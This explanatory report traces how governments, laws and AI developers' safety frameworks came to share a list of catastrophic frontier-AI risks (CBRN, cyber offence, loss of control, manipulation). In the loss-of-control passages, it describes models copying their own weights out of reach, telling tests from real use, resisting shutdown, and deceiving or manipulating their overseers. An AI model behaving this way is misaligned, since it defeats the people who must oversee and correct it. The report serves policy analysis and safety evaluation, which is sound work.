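# The standard list of catastrophic risks in frontier AI policy

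## The four risk categories and what a list of them does

Since 2023, governments, companies and expert panels have written many documents that name mostly the same dangers from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two of these dangers are AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and AI that attacks computer systems. Most of these documents add AI that escapes human control, and some add AI that manipulates people on a large scale. These four categories make up the standard list, which appears, whole or in part, in a European code of practice, the statutes of three American states, Chinese frameworks and developers' own safety policies.

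The documents cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union (EU) currently sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The American states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Few companies work at this scale. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. A policy instrument is any document meant to influence what such companies do, whether or not a court could enforce it.

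### The four categories

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to weapons or materials of these kinds. The category covers the help a model gives to someone trying to make, obtain or use them. The important measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other available tools. For example, someone with a biology degree and little laboratory practice might keep failing to grow a dangerous virus. A model gives this person uplift if it can work out from a description what went wrong, as an experienced virologist could, but little or none if it only repeats a textbook.

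Cyber offence is the use of a model to attack computer systems, or to help people attack them. At the less advanced end, sellers on underground marketplaces already offer ready-made AI tools that let less skilled people mount attacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). At the more advanced end, Anthropic released its model Mythos only to a restricted group in April 2026. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

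Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The usual example is a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to a server outside its developer's reach and keeps running there. Testers look for abilities and behaviours that could contribute to such an event. For example, AAP reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes a reassuring test result harder to trust.

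Harmful manipulation is the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale or in high-stakes decisions. For example, a chatbot could talk to several million voters in the weeks before an election, tailor its arguments to what each voter reveals, and never disclose that someone is paying for a particular result. Any one of these conversations might not look alarming. The category also covers manipulating a few people who make important decisions, such as a minister and her advisers during a crisis.

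### What happens to a model on the list's account

An example shows the practical effect of naming a danger. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell it in Paris and San Francisco. The company has signed the EU code, which is voluntary but attractive because regulators presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

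The company first needs a safety framework, a document stating which dangers it tests for, what results would trigger action and what it would then do. Under the EU chapter, the framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the company to publish its framework on its website and explain there how it judges whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". In both the EU and California, the list determines much of what the framework must cover.

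The EU code has four "specified" risks, with the same names as the four categories above, and the company must assess every one. For each, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and runs evaluations, such as sets of questions, practical tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much better people do with the model than without it. Outside evaluators normally repeat this work. The chapter says that at least 20 business days is suitable for most such evaluations. The company must also define measurable tiers of capability for each specified risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use another measure if tiers are unsuitable, so measurement is both compulsory and stricter for the risks on the list.

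The company then has to decide whether to release the model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The list determines which risks the company must assess, but the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out that providers must set their own tolerance level in advance, which makes it harder to raise just before a launch.

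Suppose tests show that a model is unusually good at changing voters' minds. In the EU, the company must compare this result with its risk tiers for harmful manipulation and justify releasing the model in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. In California, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, but it can leave this finding out because the state's list has no category for political persuasion.

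The company must also report serious incidents, both before and after release. The EU chapter's duty covers the model's whole life, including development, and California's covers incidents that arise while the company is using the model internally. The instruments classify incidents mostly by the harm they cause. The EU chapter allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. California allows fifteen days for any "critical safety incident" and 24 hours where there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shorten the ordinary period to 72 hours. If someone steals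 the model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company must tell the EU's AI Office within five days but need not tell California, which counts the theft of weights as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

The list also determines which risks developers must routinely report to officials. All three states require large developers to submit summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only as the law defines it. A company that understated its model's ability to persuade people would not violate the ban unless the statement also misdescribed how the company follows its own framework.

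### Capability, route and outcome

The four headings name different kinds of things. Chemical and nuclear weapons are means of doing harm. Loss of control is a failure that could lead to various harms or to none. Manipulation is an effect on people's minds, and cyber offence is closest to a skill. People can still use the list once they learn what goes where, but cases that fit two headings are likely to be hard to classify.

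It helps to distinguish between capabilities, routes and outcomes. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software. A route is the way a capability leads to harm. Routes are usually divided into misuse, where a person sets out to do damage, and malfunction, where the system does something nobody wanted. An outcome is the resulting damage, measured in deaths or money.

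The EU chapter partly separates these. Its appendix lists a model's capabilities separately from its "propensities", or tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals. A third list covers circumstances that make either more dangerous, for example access to tools or weak human oversight. Broad types of harm, including harm to public health and fundamental rights, are a separate category. The four specified risks draw on all of these together.

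The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sorts by route. Its three groups are malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", in the summary by Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks fall under malicious use, while loss of control falls under malfunctions, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* sets out. (The phrase "systemic risk" is a trap for readers who move between documents. In the report it covers broad social effects such as those on the labour market; in EU law it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and all four standard categories count as examples.)

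The American state laws put most weight on outcome. A danger qualifies only if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which the drafters later merged into the definition of catastrophic risk. After that change, a developer had to judge what harm might follow from its model, and could no longer settle the legal question by showing what the model can or cannot do.

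An evaluation can establish with fair confidence that a model gives good advice on a laboratory procedure. It is harder to know whether fifty people would die as a result, because that depends on who asks, what materials they can get, whether the safeguards hold and whether the police notice. No test of the model measures most of these factors. Under the EU chapter, companies are asked to estimate the probability and severity of the harm instead, and the estimate may be as loose as the word "moderate".

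The mixture also produces overlaps. If a model working unattended on a routine job breaks into another company's network, it has shown a cyber capability through a malfunction. The event fits two headings of the standard list, and someone counting incidents by category could reasonably enter it under either.

### Open and closed lists

Lists also differ in what they imply about dangers they leave out. An open list gives examples or a minimum that readers are expected to go beyond, while a closed list excludes any danger it doesn't name.

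The EU code requires a company to assess the four specified risks and to look for others across five broad types of harm. It suggests places to start, including privacy, public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. The search covers only systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A nuisance common to every chatbot would therefore not qualify.

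California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with a closed list. The definition requires an incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, and it excludes several cases, including information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. In the findings that open the statute, the legislature lists the risks more loosely, as catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", "including" hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Accounts of how much SB 53 covers could therefore differ considerably depending on which passage they quote, but only the definition creates duties.

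Closed lists have advantages. A company can tell beforehand what it must do, and officials cannot stretch the law to cover the latest scandal. But the list stays as it was when the law passed. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not of the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The pattern and the main instruments

CSIS compared nine frameworks as of June 2026: six American state bills, the EU chapter, a set of company commitments made in Seoul and a proposal from Anthropic. All six state bills cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and most cover loss of control. These three categories recur in almost all of the frameworks, but large-scale manipulation appears only in the EU chapter.

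Some of this agreement comes from states copying earlier laws. SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York signed its own law three months later and amended it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois largely modelled its act on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical".

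Copying between neighbouring legislatures cannot explain the documents written elsewhere. One is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in a series that the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. Another is the risk management framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. Its second version, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), dates to July 2026.

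| Date | Instrument | Issued by | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | US President Joe Biden | Presidential order | CSIS |
| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the UK AI Safety Summit | Joint declaration | CSIS |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Leading AI companies | Voluntary commitments | CSIS |
| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Law | CSIS |
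| 10 July 2025 | Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | European Commission | Voluntary code under the AI Act | CSET |
| 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | California | State law | Goodwin |
| 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | New York | State law | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Independent experts | Expert report | Bengio and colleagues |
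| 6 July 2026; mostly in force 1 January 2027 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Illinois | State law | Wilson Sonsini |
| 19 July 2026 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Non-binding framework | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* |

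## The first government lists, 2023 to 2024

Governments drew up their first lists of frontier AI dangers between July 2023 and May 2024. Officials borrowed from one another's lists, often word for word, and once copied a punctuation mistake. Some phrases passed from Washington to the G7 and then into EU law. The weapons, cyber and control items were all in print by the end of October 2023. Most of these early lists also included bias, discrimination or disinformation, which many later lists omit.

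### Nine dangerous capabilities

Researchers had a list before officials did. Two months before the first government text, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers should test their models for capabilities that could lead to very large harm. The 21 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Yoshua Bengio, later the first-named author of the International AI Safety Report. They gave nine capabilities and called the list non-exhaustive:

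- Cyber offence: finding flaws in computer systems, writing code to exploit them and avoiding detection once inside.
- Deception: telling convincing lies, predicting their effect and keeping track of what to hide.
- Persuasion and manipulation: shifting people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
- Political strategy: planning how someone could gain and use political influence among many competing actors.
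- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, with a biological weapon as the example.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or improving existing ones at dangerous tasks.
- Situational awareness: telling whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and behaving differently in each case.
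- Self-proliferation: breaking out of its environment, copying its own weights elsewhere, and earning money to pay for computing power.

Three of the nine capabilities (deception, persuasion and political strategy) are about influencing people. Weapons get a single entry. Loss of control has no entry of its own, and its components are spread across several others, chiefly self-proliferation and situational awareness. Shevlane and colleagues covered the rest of it by asking developers to test what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. Tests of the first kind, which they called "alignment evaluations", would check, for example, whether a model resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Until a developer had strong evidence about a model's alignment, it was to treat the model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm through misuse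 or misalignment.

By "extreme" they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also counted comparable disruption to society, such as a war between states or a significant erosion of public discourse. The thresholds in the American state laws, 50 people and $1 billion, are at least a hundred times lower.

The paper's nine capabilities were not meant to be a complete list of AI's dangers. It explicitly excluded "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. It also excluded harm from models that are simply bad at important tasks. It left out bias because developers already had tests for gender and racial bias, and the paper was proposing additions to those existing tests.

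*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published by a second group in July 2023, moved from testing to regulation and addressed the risks to public safety. Three of its six lead authors (Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and Jess Whittlestone) had also worked on the May paper, and its other contributors included people at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the companies that were about to make promises to the White House therefore employed people who had spent the spring writing about the same dangers. That makes influence on the first government list likely, but it is hard to prove from the wording, because the list and the nine capabilities share subjects but very few phrases.

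### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which sets out the commitments, covers only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already released. The companies promised to "red-team" these models, meaning testers would deliberately try to make them do harm, and to give significant attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a system to tools, including control of physical systems; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

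This list is shorter and broader than the list of nine capabilities. It omits persuasion, deception, political strategy, planning and situational awareness, and it adds bias and discrimination. The weapons entry now names particular types but not nuclear weapons, and the document contains no explanation for this omission.

Disinformation is also missing from the testing list. The companies promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the detailed text covers sound and images but not writing. Written disinformation campaigns therefore remained a concern. They also noted that the companies never said how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model.

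Eight more companies joined in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) named 20 governments that the administration had consulted while developing the commitments. The 20 include every other member of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, which was then writing its own code of conduct. American officials called the two efforts complementary. Negotiators from all seven countries therefore had good reason to know the July text when they wrote the G7 code.

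### The G7 code

The G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. This voluntary guidance asks organisations to "devote attention" in their testing to seven risks "as appropriate". The drafters plainly worked from the White House list, since they kept its order and much of its phrasing, including a clause about how cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence.

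The drafters also made the list longer. They added nuclear risks to the chemical, biological and radiological ones, completing the CBRN category, and mentioned "non-state actors" to draw attention to terrorists and other private groups. They expanded the entry on tools to cover interference with critical infrastructure, and the entry on models that copy themselves to cover models that train other models. They kept bias and discrimination and added breaches of privacy and data protection law to that entry.

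Two entries were new. One concerns threats to democratic values and human rights, including "the facilitation of disinformation". The other is the risk that a single event sets off a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The phrase "domain activity", perhaps a slip for "domain of activity", is odd enough to be easy to recognise elsewhere.

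The G7 drafters dropped a comma from the weapons entry in the White House list. This turned four stages, "development, design, acquisition, or use", into three, "development, design acquisition, or use", and "design acquisition" is meaningless. The mistake appears in both the Japanese foreign ministry's online copy and the one AGORA archived.

### Bletchley and the question of control

Neither the White House list nor the G7 list has a separate entry for loss of control. The closest item on each is models that copy themselves. The United Kingdom, which held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, brought the broader idea into government lists.

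Before the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit Introduction* set its scope as two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse included using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control meant risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body that sent policy recommendations for the summit, noted that the organisers had explicitly excluded bias, misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

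The agenda covered fewer risks than the discussion paper the UK government had published the week before. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, that paper covered societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. The participants also went beyond the agenda. The chair's statement, which the UK government released afterwards, describes misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", then reports substantive discussion about AI's wider effects on society.

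Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the resulting text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China was among them, though it endorsed none of the other early lists. The central sentence on frontier models attributes substantial risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Those are the two categories from the scope paper, in more diplomatic language.

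The declaration is brief about particular dangers. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier systems might "amplify risks such as disinformation". They did not mention weapons of any kind. They called fairness, bias and privacy critically important issues in an earlier paragraph about AI in general, but did not include them in the paragraph on frontier models. Disinformation appears in both paragraphs, although it had reportedly been out of scope.

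### Recital 110 and the missing comma

EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act during these same months. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. They create no duties, but people rely on them to interpret the law, and the EU code's drafters later drew on Recital 110 of the Act. *Recital 110*, as published by the European Commission, contains two lists of systemic risks. One, in the EU's own terms, covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The other attributes its contents to "international approaches" without naming any.

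The wording makes it fairly easy to name them.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Cyber | "can aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "can enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
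| Copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | the same as the G7 |
| Chain reaction | none | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | the same as the G7 |

The recital is missing the same comma. Two drafters could make that mistake independently, but they are unlikely to have also both written "an entire domain activity". The remaining differences look like the result of quick editing. In the G7 code, barriers might fall "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The recital omits "non-state actors, for", leaving "including for weapons development", which makes weapons development just one example of what becomes easier. In the cyber entry, someone reordered the sentence and dropped the word "which", leaving the ungrammatical "the ways in vulnerability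 discovery". The recital also omits the reminder about defensive uses.

The recital's first item comes from the Bletchley declaration. Its wording on intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" matches the declaration exactly, and the G7 code contains nothing like it. The remaining items come from the G7 code, which had adapted five of its seven entries from the White House list.

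It is less certain how the wording reached the AI Act. The European Commission worked on both the G7 code and the Act. In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, it dated its work on a code to a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council on 31 May 2023, and called the result consistent with the rules then under negotiation. The same officials may have copied the text from one to the other, or negotiators from a member state or the European Parliament may have taken it from a public document. In either case, a sentence that American officials and seven companies agreed on in July 2023, as a voluntary promise about testing, became part of the official explanation of a binding European law.

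### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day the G7 code came out. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The part that matters most here is a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or that someone could easily modify to perform, very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples:

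- making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many possible targets;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The definition's three examples are the standard list without manipulation. They were introduced with "such as", so the list was open, but the definition named no other dangers. Shevlane and colleagues had listed deception separately, whereas here it appeared only as a way of escaping control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to try to block users from the dangerous capability. The definition was therefore based on what the model could do, as was the rule of thumb that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed in May.

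Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, the reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state laws now use. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied whether or not anyone had shown that the model could help build a weapon.

The order also contained a second list. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring and using biological weapons; the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; the use of tools to influence real or virtual events; and self-replication. These are four of the five subjects in the July commitments, in the same order, with bias and discrimination left out.

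The administration was still concerned about bias. The order opens by listing fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and one of its eight guiding principles is equity and civil rights. But the drafters separated bias from security. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government about security under the Defense Production Act. The agencies that dealt with housing, hiring, health care and the courts were responsible for bias, in AI of every size. In July the same companies had promised to test for both security risks and bias.

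The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and he mentioned AI only in the title of the revoked order. He also told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the cancelled orders.

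Executive Order 14409, a successor issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. It leaves officials to define which "covered frontier models" it applies to, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, towards security. Of Biden's three examples, only cyber is still used to decide which models need federal attention. The test does not cover biological weapons or the evasion of human control, though a model that scores highly on it may well be dangerous in those ways too.

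### Seoul

The shortest of the early lists came from the follow-up summit, the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative endorsed its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse this statement. The ministers named two sources of "severe risks": models that might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight.

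The ministers' list omits nuclear and radiological weapons. It also omits cyber offence, which the other five texts all mention in some form. This is weak evidence that the ministers thought cyber attacks unimportant, because they were giving examples when they wrote that severe risks "could be posed" in the two ways they listed, and elsewhere they called for guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks".

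In other respects the Seoul wording is more exact than anything before it. "Meaningfully assist" requires a real difference to what someone can do, which is close to the idea of uplift. The weapons phrase seems to come from arms control rather than from the White House text. It covers means of delivery as well as "production", which the earlier lists leave out, and the ministers cited the chemical and biological weapons conventions beside it. They also said that a model might evade oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This puts manipulation back on a government list, but only when the model manipulates the people supervising it, so swaying voters at a customer's request would not count.

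The ministers also promised to work on thresholds in time for the next summit in France. A threshold is the point at which a risk would become severe unless someone reduced it. Leading companies made a similar promise in their own Seoul commitments. Setting a threshold requires a measurable capability, so this work favoured short lists of fairly well-defined dangers.

### What dropped out

The table below compares the six texts. It uses the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on frontier models.

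| Danger | White House | Executive Order 14110 | G7 | Bletchley | Recital 110 | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | yes | yes | yes | "biotechnology" | yes | yes |
| Radiological | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nuclear | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cyber | yes | yes | yes | "cybersecurity" | yes | no |
| Loss or evasion of control | self-replication only | yes | self-replication only | yes | yes | yes |
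| Training other models | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Disinformation | no | elsewhere in the order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bias and discrimination | yes | elsewhere in the order | yes | elsewhere in the declaration | yes | no |
| Chain reactions | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Wherever governments were deciding which models needed special scrutiny, as in the executive order's definition and the Seoul paragraphs on severe risk, they kept the weapons and control items and left out the social ones. The lists did not get steadily shorter over time, however. The G7 made the White House list longer, and the longest list is the recital, which is part of a law that came into force after the Seoul summit.

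One possible reason is that they kept only the risks developers can test for. That would explain why they left out chain reactions and damage to democratic values, which depend on much more than the model. Shevlane and colleagues gave the same reason for excluding structural risks. But it wouldn't explain why they left out bias, which developers were already measuring in 2023, when tests for help with biological weapons were still new.

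Scale is a better reason for leaving bias off the list. A discriminatory hiring system can harm many people without causing a disaster, and a small model can discriminate as easily as a large one, so it makes sense to deal with the problem through rules on hiring. Disinformation is harder to exclude on these grounds. Shevlane and colleagues counted a serious erosion of public discourse as an extreme harm, and the governments at Bletchley thought that frontier models in particular might make disinformation worse.

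Critics at the time suspected that AI companies promoted the idea of a "frontier" to postpone regulation of the products they were already selling, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. The July 2023 commitments give this suspicion some support, since they exempted every model already released. The executive order is evidence against it, because Biden also used the order to direct agencies to act on discrimination by existing systems. That protection ended when Trump revoked the order. California, New York and Illinois later put versions of the order's CBRN, cyber and control examples into their definitions of catastrophic risk, but none added bias.

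## Company safety frameworks and the categories they test

The early government texts named dangers but gave no way to recognise them in a particular model. The governments at Bletchley worried about "biotechnology", for example, which is too broad a category to test for. Developers had to decide who might misuse a model, which of its abilities would enable the misuse, and what they would do if a test found those abilities. They set out these decisions in safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

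A company first has to choose which risks to turn into categories, and OpenAI has published its criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, and the capability must meet all five criteria to count. The measurability requirement probably excludes the most. A plausible and severe danger can stay off the list because nobody knows how to test a model for it.

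### One CBRN threshold, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, shows how the process works for CBRN weapons.

It begins with threat scenarios. Staff look for the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The framework mentions "reference scenarios" for CBRN but does not describe them. Meta gave more detail in its 2025 framework, which METR quotes. In one of its scenarios, small cells of people with low or moderate skill learn to carry out complex biological laboratory procedures consistently.

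The second step is the capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the CBRN level if, in these scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not quantify "severe". In version 3.1, it added a lower level for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

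Google DeepMind runs its tests, or "early warning evaluations", before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, and again if a later version is so much more capable that the old safety argument may no longer hold. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has warning before a model becomes dangerous. If a new model passes the alert threshold, for example by doing unexpectedly well at diagnosing failed virology experiments, staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may respond by moving the alert threshold.

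The last step is to apply two kinds of safeguards. The first protects the model's weights from theft. For CBRN, the company recommends "Security level 2+", a standard from the think tank RAND with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It doesn't recommend a higher level because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft. The second limits what users can do with the model. It includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, checking users' identities and paying people to report ways around the safeguards. A model at the critical level also needs a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve it before release.

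That body may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can reason that its own release adds little risk. The company may also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The threshold alone is therefore not enough to predict what the company would do with a model that crossed it.

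### How the thresholds compare

Most large developers follow roughly this sequence, but they set their thresholds at different points. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework, and METR's quotations from OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
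| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy them | None given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
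| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Microsoft, "High" | Experts, or people with medium skill | Develop and deliver a novel threat (experts) or a known one (medium skill) | None given |

The baseline becomes more important as models improve. If a company measured uplift against what was freely available on the day of the test, each competitor's release would lower the result, and a very dangerous model could score close to zero because similar models were already available. OpenAI avoids this by using a 2021 baseline, and Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for novel weapons. Google DeepMind also uses a fixed baseline for its threshold, but it considers competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own.

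None of these thresholds is a test score. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does use one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety, xAI sets a numerical limit for biological and chemical risk, measured on its own set of benign and restricted questions. An outsider with the questions could check whether a model had passed. But xAI does not tie the limit to any particular threat scenario, so it is hard to know how much danger a given score represents.

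Companies also test for less than the full range of CBRN risks. Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its latest account of its practices, defines the category as CBRN but says that the company mainly builds safeguards against chemical and biological threats. It treats nuclear weapons differently because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the problem, and because a bomb maker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to put biology first, but they also mean that under a law covering nuclear risk, companies must assess something they say they can't fully assess without classified information.

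### The first categories and the current ones

Anthropic organised the first version of its policy, in September 2023, more by level of danger than by subject. It defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, and promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A model needed stricter safeguards if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or if it showed early signs of "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without help.

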